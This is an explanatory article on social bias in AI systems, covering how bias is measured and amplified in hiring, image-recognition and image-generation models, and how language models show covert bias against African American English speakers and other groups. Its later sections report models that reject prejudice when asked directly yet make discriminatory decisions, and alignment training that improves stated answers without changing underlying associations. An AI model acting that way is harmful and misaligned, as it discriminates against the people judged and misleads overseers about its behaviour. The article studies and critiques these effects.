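# Hidden social bias in AI models: how it is amplified, why it is hard to detect in use, and who is represented in AI governance

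## What social bias, amplification and detection mean

Social bias in an AI model is a systematic difference in how the model treats or depicts people by group, such as race, gender, age, disability or dialect. The difference can be slight if it recurs over thousands of decisions, but one bad decision about one person is not enough to count as bias. Statisticians also use the word "bias", without reference to social groups, for an estimate that is off on average, such as a forecast that always predicts delivery a few hours too early.

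Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, dates the academic field to the late 1990s. In 1996 Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished bias that comes from social institutions, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges only when people use a system. Researchers, journalists and auditors have since found social bias in image recognition, language models, health care, hiring and welfare. Often the system had already passed some check, and the bias was found when someone compared outcomes across groups or tried the system as people really used it. How much say the affected people have depends on who sits on the committees that govern AI and what those committees can do.

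### How a model picks up group differences

In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing out the rules for a decision. The examples might be old job applications and the recruiters' decisions on them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded decisions as closely as possible, and the model then applies the pattern to new people. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) that a learning algorithm has no general way to tell a pattern worth learning, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from a stereotype, such as the idea that girls like pink. The difference lies in social norms and moral judgement, not in the numbers.

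The recorded outcome can also be a poor measure of what people care about. An employer who wants "good employees" may train a model on performance reviews, and the model then learns whatever prejudices the reviewing managers had. A health-care algorithm had a similar fault because it predicted cost instead of illness. Small groups also supply fewer examples, so if they differ from the majority in ways that matter to the task, the model will tend to be less accurate about them.

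Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next. They are first pre-trained on a vast body of text, then given alignment training, which makes them follow instructions and stated values. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at successive points in training. Biases appeared very early in pre-training and stayed roughly stable afterwards, with only some types shifting slightly. The study concludes that developers must intervene during pre-training, which goes a little further than the evidence. The later training these models received left the biases in place, but the study does not rule out that other later training could remove them.

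Removing group membership from a model's inputs usually fails to remove bias, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. For example, the age at which someone began programming correlates with gender, but it may also matter for a programming job, so an employer cannot simply discard it. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, shows that many features, each only weakly related to gender, can together predict it with high accuracy. A model without the gender column then makes nearly the same decisions as a model with it.

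Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this on invented résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They left out names and added only lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. They then asked language models to guess both, and scored the guesses from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored 0.13 on ethnicity with none of these lines and about 0.97 with languages alone. Gender took more clues, with scores of 0.47 for languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with all four. The added lines were deliberately stereotyped (volunteering at a mosque, building custom PCs), so an ordinary résumé would probably reveal less.

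### Measuring a difference

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and a model recommends 50 of the As and 35 of the Bs for interview. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the model recommends or selects, here 50% for the As and 35% for the Bs. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, so for the Bs it is 35/50, or 0.70.

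Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally points to adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which were still in the federal code in June 2026. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. With 100 people in each group, chance would produce a gap this wide about three times in a hundred. If each group had 20 people and the model picked ten As and seven Bs, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in three.

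Error rates measure how often decisions are wrong, which selection rates do not. Suppose the same model also flags applicants it predicts have lied on their forms, and that each group has 90 honest applicants and 10 dishonest ones. The model flags 9 of the honest applicants in group A and 18 in group B. The false positive rate, the share of honest applicants who are flagged, is therefore 10% for group A and 20% for group B. If the model also correctly flags 8 of the 10 dishonest applicants in each group, it makes 31 mistakes among 200 people, an overall error rate of 15.5%. An employer who looks only at the overall rate cannot tell that honest applicants in group B are flagged twice as often as those in group A.

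An equal selection rate does not guarantee fairness either. *Classification* explains that a company can hire the same share of two groups while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen hires will do worse on average, and their group will get a bad record because of the company's carelessness.

### Reproducing, amplifying and creating a bias

Suppose the employer's model learned from past decisions in which recruiters interviewed 50 of every 100 As and 40 of every 100 Bs. If the model had recommended 50 and 40, it would have reproduced the recruiters' bias. A British medical school had an admissions program like this in the 1980s. According to a medical journal cited in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced what was there before.

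At 50 and 35 the model amplifies the bias: its output shows a stronger link between group and outcome than the data did. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners' work, puts the measure in its simplest form:

bias amplification = gap between groups in the model's output − gap between groups in the data

Here that is 15 − 10, or 5 percentage points. A negative result would mean that the model reduces the bias. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that zero means the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels in the dataset, which may be very biased.

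A model can amplify a bias in its data by making as few mistakes as possible. Suppose a model has no information about applicants except whether they belong to group A or group B, and past recruiters accepted 60% of As and 40% of Bs. Any given A was more likely to be accepted and any given B to be rejected, so the model makes the fewest mistakes by accepting every A and rejecting every B. This widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100. The amplification comes from turning scores into yes-or-no decisions, since a model that reported scores of 60% and 40% would have reproduced the original gap. Real models have other evidence to use, which brings the results closer to the data. In controlled experiments, Hall and colleagues found amplification mainly where a model could recognise the group more easily than the thing it was supposed to classify.

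A model can also create a bias that its training data never contained. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring manager for 40 rounds. In each round the model filled one job from four candidates, one from each of four invented peoples, and then learned whether the hire had worked out. Every candidate had the same 90% chance of success in every job, but the models still began to sort the peoples into different kinds of work. The study measured this sorting on an index from 0, where each group is spread evenly over four classes of job, to 2, where each group is confined to one class. Random assignment scored 0.25, human players 0.84 and the leading models 1.39 on average. Which group ended up in which jobs varied from run to run, so the models are very unlikely to have learned these particular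 stereotypes in training.

The game does not penalize sorting, because everybody succeeds 90% of the time and a manager who sticks with whatever worked first loses nothing. When the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, the models generally spread the jobs more evenly. Still, the result shows that clean training data would not guarantee unbiased decisions.

### Amplified compared with what

A claim that a model amplifies bias means little until somebody names what the model is being compared with. The employer's model recommends 50 As and 35 Bs, a gap of 15 points. Compared with its training records (50 and 40), it widens the gap by 5 points. If the employer's present recruiters would pick 50 and 30 without the model, then compared with them it narrows the gap by 5 points. And if the two groups in the population are equally qualified, the full 15 points are unwarranted. All three statements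 can be true at once, so a vendor and a critic could each cite the one that supports their case.

Researchers measure amplification against different baselines. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, use the data on which a model trained. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) instead uses the labels in the test data, to separate what the model does from what the data already contained and to allow for test data that differ from the training data. Studies of language models often compare the model with people. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, write that effects in these models typically exceed both the training data and the humans who produced it, which combines two baselines. They also report that nearly all of the research they review came from outsiders who had no access to the training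 data. Outsiders studying a commercial chatbot can therefore often compare it only with people, and the result depends on which people, and on how candid they were with the researcher.

### Why a system in use differs from a system under test

A bias audit is a structured check of a system's outcomes by group, which the maker, the user or an outsider may carry out. An audit before deployment, meaning before the system is used on real people or tasks, relies on guesses about the conditions of use. The people may differ from those in the test data, or may change over the years while the model stays the same. The instructions may also differ, which can change the result. When Tan and colleagues had 18 language models compare résumés head to head, Indian candidates ranked lowest. When the same models scored each résumé separately, Malay women ranked lowest. Men ranked above women in all four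 ethnic groups under separate scoring, but below them among Indian and Malay candidates in the head-to-head comparisons. An auditor who tested only one method would have warned the employer about the wrong group if the employer used the other.

Language models can also have covert bias, which appears in a model's decisions but contradicts its answers to direct questions about that bias. A test made up of direct questions will miss it.

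The people who use a model's output can also introduce bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "deployment bias" for harm that arises when a human acts on a prediction from a system that its developers built as if the prediction were itself the decision. A recruiter might follow the model about Bs and overrule it about As, and no test of the model alone would detect that.

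Records are often the obstacle. Nobody can compute a selection rate by race without knowing the applicants' race, and many employers do not know it. Other records exist, but companies keep them private. Marin-Llobet and colleagues complain that other kinds of safety evaluators have begun to get deeper access to models while researchers who study bias have not, and they ask for training checkpoints, older models and the sources of the data. (One of the three owns shares in a company that works on debiasing, though it does not build language models.)

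The employer will find out how the 35 Bs do if it hires them, but no record will show how the other 65 would have done. If the model wrongly turned down 20 good people, the employer's files won't show the mistake, and those files will be used to train the next model. Players in Wu and colleagues' hiring game likewise saw results only for the candidates they chose. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists this feedback, in which biased output becomes training data, as one of four mechanisms that recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people.

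### Who has a say

An audit measures gaps between groups, but people still choose which groups to compare, how wide a gap is too wide, and whether the system goes ahead. The OECS entry reports the objection that mathematical definitions of fairness leave out how such power is divided between the people who run a system and the people it is used to judge. Marin-Llobet and colleagues, for instance, assign the work of reform to industry, academia and government, and none of it to the people the models are used to judge.

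The affected community is everyone a system makes decisions about, especially the groups it has treated worse. A governance body is a committee, panel, council or standards group that advises on AI or sets rules for it. An affected community can have a lot of say in such a body's work or very little, and official terms like "engagement" and "inclusion" tend to obscure the difference.

Consultation gives a community the least influence. The hypothetical employer might survey members of group B before it buys the model, or hold a public meeting, and then do as it likes. A seat on the committee gives the community more influence. A member from group B can read the vendor's documents, ask questions and vote, but on a committee of fifteen that member can still lose every vote by fourteen to one. Power to decide or stop means the employer cannot go ahead if the community refuses, either because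 its members have enough votes to block the purchase or because a rule gives them a veto.

A seat may give its holder less power than it appears to if the committee can only advise, since nobody has to follow even a unanimous vote. A member who belongs to group B also does not necessarily speak for it, because others in the group may have had no part in choosing that person and no way to replace them.

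## Image models that exaggerate the patterns in their data

Researchers first measured bias amplification in models that recognise what people in photographs are doing. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used imSitu, a collection of web photographs labelled with the activity, such as cooking or driving, and with who or what takes part in it. They kept the 212 activities that people carry out, which left about 60,000 images. They trained a model on some of these images and had it label the activity and the person doing it in others.

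A man was doing the cooking in 33% of the training images of cooking, and a woman in the other 67%. In the model's labels for new images, the men's share fell to 16% and the women's rose to 84%. (The abstract reports this result as 33% and 68%, but those figures are the gaps between women and men, not shares.)

Zhao and colleagues computed a bias score for each pair of an activity and a gender:

b(cooking, woman) = cooking images in which a woman cooks ÷ cooking images in which a woman or a man cooks

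Amplification is the score in the model's labels minus the score in the training data, here 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. For the model as a whole they took an average:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ number of activities) × Σ [b in the model's labels − b in the training data]

For each activity, the sum includes only the gender with more than half of the training images.

The average amplification for imSitu was 0.050, or 5 percentage points. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, but some changed a great deal. Men's share of the people serving fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of the people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. A similar test on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, gave an average of 0.036 across 66 kinds of object.

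### Why a model overuses the commoner answer

Suppose a test set has 300 cooking images, 200 of women and 100 of men. In half of them the cook's gender is plain, and in the other half only the hands are visible. The unclear half contains 100 women and 50 men, and all the model has to go on there is that two thirds of cooks are women. Like a hiring model that knows only an applicant's group, it makes the fewest mistakes by giving the commoner answer every time. It then reports women in all 150 unclear images as well as in the 100 clear images of women. That is 250 of the 300, or 83%. In this simple case:

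amplification = share of images in which gender is unclear × minority's share of the data

That gives 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.17, the same as in the imSitu cooking images. The match depends on assuming that half the images are unclear, so it shows that ordinary uncertainty can produce a change of that size, but not that it did so in imSitu.

Zhao and colleagues found more amplification in activities where one gender accounted for at least 70% of the training images, although this formula predicts the least amplification for the most lopsided activities. This is probably because most photographs contain some evidence of gender. If an activity is split almost evenly, weak evidence can change the model's answer in either direction, and the mistakes about men and women roughly cancel out. Weak evidence is seldom enough to change the answer when the split is 80 to 20, so most mistakes favor the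 more common gender.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the amplification by adjusting the model's labels for all the test images together, aiming to keep each activity's gender split within 5 percentage points of the training data. Average amplification fell by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the share of cooking images labeled as showing a man rose only from 16% to 20%.

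### Separating two directions of error

Wang and Russakovsky found that this formula can record a fall in bias when a model has exaggerated a pattern. Men are about 71% of the people in COCO but only 56% of those pictured with ovens, so ovens are associated with women more than the overall numbers would suggest. The formula classifies the oven as a male object because 56% is more than half. The trained model predicted even fewer men with ovens, which strengthened the link with women, but the formula scored this as −0.10, a fall in bias.

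The formula can also give very different scores to equally serious mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 50 women in a dataset are painting, and 10 of the 50 men are. One model misses the ten men who are painting and makes no other mistakes. All the painters it reports are women, so it scores 40/40 − 40/50, or 0.20. Another model finds those ten men but wrongly labels the ten women who aren't painting as painters. It also makes ten mistakes in the direction of the stereotype, but it scores only 50/60 − 40/50, or about 0.03.

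The formula also doesn't show which way the influence runs. Men were 70% of the people with keyboards in COCO and 83% in the model's predictions. Either a man in the picture made the model more likely to report a keyboard, or a keyboard made it more likely to report a man. To find out which, Wang and Russakovsky compared the predictions with the true labels. In pictures of men, the model reported keyboards too rarely (0.20% of the time instead of 0.32%). In pictures with keyboards, it reported a man too often (78% of the time instead of 70%). The error came from how the model recognised gender, so a better keyboard detector would not have helped.

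Their replacement, directional bias amplification, gives two separate numbers. They start from these differences, where P(x | y) means the share of images with y that also have x:

group to task: P(model reports the task | person is in the group) − P(task is present | person is in the group)

task to group: P(model reports the group | task is present) − P(person is in the group | task is present)

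A "task" here is whatever the model has to recognise, such as a keyboard or painting. If a group and a task appear together less often than they would by chance, the measure flips the sign of the difference, so a positive number always means that the existing link has become stronger. It then averages over all pairs of group and task. *DPA* (2024) builds a later measure on the same two directions.

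The two numbers can move in opposite directions. When Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in COCO images with masks, the older measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people's gender had made the bias worse. The group-to-task number fell from 0.001 to −0.005, since the model had less information about gender to skew its predictions of objects. The task-to-group number rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model now had to infer gender from the surroundings. To reduce task-to-group bias, Wang and Russakovsky suggest that products not report gender unless they need to. A captioning system, for instance, could write "person" every time.

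The amplification score is also easy to shift. The COCO model predicted a man in 75.6% of images, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky changed the threshold for predicting "man" so that the overall share matched the true figure, and amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction by Zhao and colleagues had only reduced it to 0.021. Much of the original effect on COCO therefore came from where the developers had set this threshold.

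A model with a low amplification score can still make more mistakes about one group than about another. COMPAS predicts whether criminal defendants in the US will reoffend. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in its predictions at nearly every threshold, but the false positive rates for two racial groups were far apart at all realistic thresholds. The measure is better suited to tasks with a known right answer, such as detecting whether a picture contains an oven. Arrest records, which typically supply the labels for systems like COMPAS, may be biased.

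### When amplification arises

In ordinary photographs, researchers cannot control how easy it is to tell a person's gender. Hall and colleagues therefore built a task with artificial groups. They randomly divided the kinds of object in standard collections of small pictures into two classes, which a model had to tell apart. They inverted some pictures, as in a photographic negative, and treated inverted and normal pictures as two groups. In a typical run, they inverted 20% of one class and 80% of the other. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so the researchers can measure exactly how much a model relies on it.

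The models consistently amplified the bias in their data when inversion was more common in one class than the other but didn't identify the class perfectly. Amplification generally increased with the bias in the data until that bias was nearly complete. There was no bias to amplify when inversion was equally common in both classes, and the bias could not increase further when inversion identified the class perfectly.

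Amplification also varied with model size. Small models amplified strongly, medium-sized ones least, and the largest somewhat more than the medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model relies on inversion because it can detect little else, while a large model can detect both the object and the inversion, and may use the inversion to become more confident in its answers. They also examined overconfidence, which occurs when, for example, a model gives answers with 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. Overconfidence and amplification rose together among the larger models, but amplification fell as overconfidence rose among the smaller ones, so overconfidence cannot fully explain amplification.

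More training data reduced amplification once the dataset had reached a certain size. Very small datasets also produced little amplification, probably because the models had not learned the pattern. Developers can also affect amplification through regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. The penalty that minimised amplification was more than twice the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may get more amplification than necessary.

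Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models could detect inversion but not yet recognize the objects. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the models had to detect inversion and the objects marked the groups. These models weakened the bias early in training. In another test, the researchers blended two pictures, one marking the class and the other the group. The models weakened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture dominated.

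These experiments measured only how group membership affects the model's predictions of the task. The cooking and keyboard cases seem to run the other way, since the activity or object was probably easier to recognise than the person's gender. In both directions, the model seems to use what it can recognise easily to guess the rest. Hall and colleagues tested only artificial groups and choices between two classes, so the exact effects of model size and training data may not carry over to real photographs.

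### A theory of unequal errors

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, analyses bias amplification mathematically. It studies ridge regression, a standard method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. In one version, the features first pass through a random layer, which imitates a very simple neural network. The researchers can vary the model's size by changing the layer's width.

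They also define amplification differently, as a ratio:

amplification = error gap between groups under one shared model ÷ error gap when each group has its own model

Suppose separate models have error rates of 10% for group A and 14% for group B, a gap of 4 points. If a shared model has error rates of 9% and 17%, its gap is 8 points, and the ratio of this gap to the first is 2. Any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

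The theory gives formulas for each group's expected error, so researchers can calculate where amplification should appear without training a model for each case. The formulas show that a shared model can amplify bias even if the groups are the same size and no misleading feature is tied to either. In the setting where the researchers varied regularisation, models with more parameters (adjustable weights) than training examples generally amplified the gap, and models with fewer generally reduced it. Strong regularisation or a short training time kept the ratio near 1, so developers may be able to avoid amplification by adjusting either one. Some differences in error remained however large the model became.

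That is compatible with Hall and colleagues' finding that amplification was greatest early in training, because the two use different measures. Hall and colleagues counted how often a model assigned each group to a class, whereas this theory compares how large the errors are for each group, and a model can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

Subramonian and colleagues also tested neural networks on pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. They gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones wrong labels. Networks trained on each colour separately had very different error rates, but a network trained on both did about equally well on each, because what it learned from the cleaner red examples also helped with the green. The theory had predicted this smaller gap. Its formulas assume roughly normally distributed data and a linear model, so they indicate only what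 can happen in large image models.

### Stereotypes in image generators

An image generator turns a written request, or prompt, into a picture. The prompt usually leaves most details open, so the model fills them in. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used and openly documented generator. They asked for "a photo of the face of" various people and made 100 images for each description. "An attractive person" produced mostly faces close to a white ideal, and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned ones. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin.

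Researchers compared AI-generated images of people in ten occupations with US labour statistics. An automated classifier labelled 99% of the software developers in the images as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US workforce. It labelled every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant as female. The racial figures are rough because the classifier assigned each face to whichever of three categories (white, Black or Asian) it most resembled.

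Bianchi and colleagues also tested DALL-E, an image generator to which OpenAI had added measures against stereotypes. Its pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both genders. But when the researchers asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person appeared to be listening to someone else. They looked for striking cases, so their examples don't show how common such failures are.

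Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerated its own training data, a public collection of captioned web images called LAION. They took 62 occupations and made 500 images for each of four prompts. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, their measure is:

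amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, women were 25% of the training images but 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. Across all occupations and prompts, the average amplification was 12.57 points.

Most of that average came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In LAION, 68% of the captions for female mechanics specified gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't specify gender, so the fair comparison is between the generated images and training images whose captions don't specify it either. Women were 10% of the engineers in both sets.

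Leaving out captions that mention gender cut average amplification to 8.66 points. Also limiting the comparison to captions worded like the prompts lowered it to 4.35. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68, but this figure understates the amplification because many of those captions specified a gender. Among captions that did not, amplification was 2.05 points.

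Someone who asks for an engineer gets the same 10% whatever the cause, but the finding suggests a different remedy. Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting captions to match the way people write prompts, which could reduce the skew if the model largely reproduces the patterns in images whose captions resemble prompts. Some amplification remained for two of the four prompts, and small changes in wording had large effects. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

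These results do not contradict Bianchi and colleagues, who compared the images with the workforce rather than with the training data. Wang and Russakovsky had already shown how much the baseline matters, using a language model that fills in missing words. Its task-to-group amplification was 0.137 when measured against an even split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 when the same answers were measured against US labour figures.

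### Newer generators

The image models that Bianchi, Seshadri and their colleagues tested are now several generations old. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial systems from companies including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, starting in July 2025. Each system received 75 prompts that did not mention gender, 25 for each of three types of job.

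| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Typically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, and for typically male jobs they do. For typically female jobs, Contreras also reports fewer men in the images than in the workforce, but the paper's own tables show slightly more. The results look more like a general tilt towards men, with stronger stereotypes in some systems.

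An overall count can hide such a stereotype. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 46.7% of its images, which looks close to balanced. But men were 96% of the people in typically male jobs and 4% in typically female ones, and Gen-4 had the highest amplification of the 13 systems. Amazon's Nova Canvas had a similar overall figure, 48.6%, but men were 64% of the people in typically male jobs and 37.5% in typically female ones, so the jobs in its images were less divided by gender than they are in the workforce. Strong amplification is therefore avoidable, though Contreras could only guess how Amazon avoided it. Each system made only 25 images per type of job, so small differences between systems mean little. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool.

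In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77% in the two oldest versions, rose to 81% in the third (SDXL), and fell to 70% in the fourth (SD 3 Medium). The newest version was the fairest by this measure, but the share of people classed as white rose slightly, from 57% in the oldest version to 62% in the newest.

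Gupta and Brown define an "amplification gap" as women's share of the images minus their share of the US workforce. The gap averaged between −20 and −31 points, depending on the model version. It measures how underrepresented women are, so it can be large even when the images reverse a stereotype. Women are 82% of US social workers but were only 22% of the social workers that one version generated, whereas exaggerating the stereotype would have raised their share above 82%.

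Automated counts may also miss what viewers notice. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared standard bias measures with people's ratings of images from five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3. The measures only partly matched the ratings.

Companies have since released newer systems such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, so the ranking of models in Contreras's test may no longer hold. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) includes both in an audit of 27 generators. Its prompts combine eight occupations with 14 terms for race or nationality and two for sex. Some prompts omit one of these to show what a system draws by default.

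## Language models that reject prejudice when asked and act on it when not

Anyone who generates enough pictures of engineers can see that most show men, but bias is harder to spot in a language model that rejects it in conversation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people. But *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of covert bias in the model. When asked to describe a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and choose who should lead each of two workshops, GPT-4 tended to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management.

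### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. One original begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

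For each word, they compared the two versions of every tweet, in essence like this:

association = average over all pairs of log [P(word | African American English) ÷ P(word | Standard American English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive. A word that is equally likely after both versions scores zero.

The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans chose the five adjectives that best described an ethnic group. For GPT-2 and two other older models, the five adjectives most strongly tied to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five chosen for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name,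 the models gave much more positive adjectives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive ones, such as "brilliant", but their adjectives for speakers of the dialect were all negative.

Hofmann and colleagues also had the models match the people who wrote the tweets to jobs. The jobs least associated with African American English included professor, psychologist and economist, and those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. Jobs more strongly associated with African American English tended to be less prestigious, though the association accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

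In a mock trial for an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard dialect. In a second trial, the defendant had committed murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with the standard dialect. Unlike a real court, the models had only the tweet to judge by, so the trials are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its likely size in a real case.

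Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text containing errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard text could not adequately explain the models' response to African American English. The stereotypes also became stronger as a text contained more features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to".

Larger models understood the dialect better and expressed less open prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice. The researchers also tested the effect of human feedback training, a common form of alignment training in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer, by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans as a named group improved from 0.22 to 1.05. Those for speakers of the dialect moved from −1.15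 to −1.03, a change that chance could easily produce. Human feedback widened the gap between open and covert stereotypes by making the open ones more favorable. The paper's discussion describes covert prejudice as stronger in models with this training, but the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 found no significant difference.

### Pairing words and people

Bai and colleagues looked for covert bias across many more groups. They tested eight models, all trained on human feedback: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, and four models based on Meta's Llama. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. In one test, where the text gives too little information to answer the questions, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

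Their first test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. People tend to be faster when the pairings fit a stereotype. Reaction times would mean little for a language model, so Bai and colleagues gave each model a shuffled list of words and had it write one of two names or labels next to each. They scored the answers like this:

bias = share of group A's words that fit the stereotype of A + share of group B's words that fit the stereotype of B − 1

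In one run, GPT-4 was asked to label 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl" and gave each label to seven. Five of the seven "girl" subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven "boy" subjects were in science, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, a balanced one 0, and a perfectly reversed one −1. When GPT-4 sorted eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it labelled every pleasant word "white" and every unpleasant one "black", for a score of 1.

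In the second test, models had to decide between two people. For example, a model might write profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job.

The tests covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that included age. Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of them in each test, and it was strongest for race in both. The 19 appear to include sexual orientation, where the models favoured gay people, so the count does not cover only prejudice against disadvantaged groups.

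The paper's overall test statistics imply an average effect of about 0.42 standard deviations for word associations and 0.22 for decisions. For a choice between two options, an effect of 0.22 means that the models made the discriminatory choice about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The decision results exclude the roughly 20% of decision prompts that the models refused to answer, though the models never refused to sort words.

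GPT-4 was less biased when it was asked about one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time when asked whether they should study the humanities.

### What alignment training might be doing

Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute covert bias to alignment training, which they say teaches a model to give the unbiased answer without changing the association that drives its decisions. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this could happen because developers recognise open racism, filter it out of the data and train against it, while few people notice prejudice about dialect. Common feedback datasets also contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike.

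*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the proposed mechanism by giving two small Llama models preference training on data about harmless answers and measuring bias every 100 steps. For the indirect test, a model filled the two blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" from a list of ten men's and women's names. For the direct test, it rated how far it agreed with the stereotyped version of the sentence. As the mechanism predicts, agreement fell during training, nearly to zero in the larger model, while the indirect score stayed within a narrow range.

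*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment training can make indirect bias worse. The researchers compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Its agreement with racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the share of its word-sorting answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random answers would give 50%. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's share was only 38.5%.

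Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model interprets "black" and "white" as colours, so it doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. To check, they copied a smaller Llama model's internal activity for these words into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned version leaned towards colour, while the unaligned version treated the two as about equally likely. They then inserted activity associated with race while the aligned model was sorting words, and its share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

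This account makes one of the most striking results in Bai and colleagues' study harder to interpret. English speakers use "black" in phrases like "black mood" that have nothing to do with people, and a model that treats the word as a colour may be reproducing that usage. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found less bias with African names than with the word "black". But the account does not explain the dialect results, because those prompts contained no racial labels or colour words. The unaligned Llama model may also have scored closer to 50% partly because it was worse at following the instructions.

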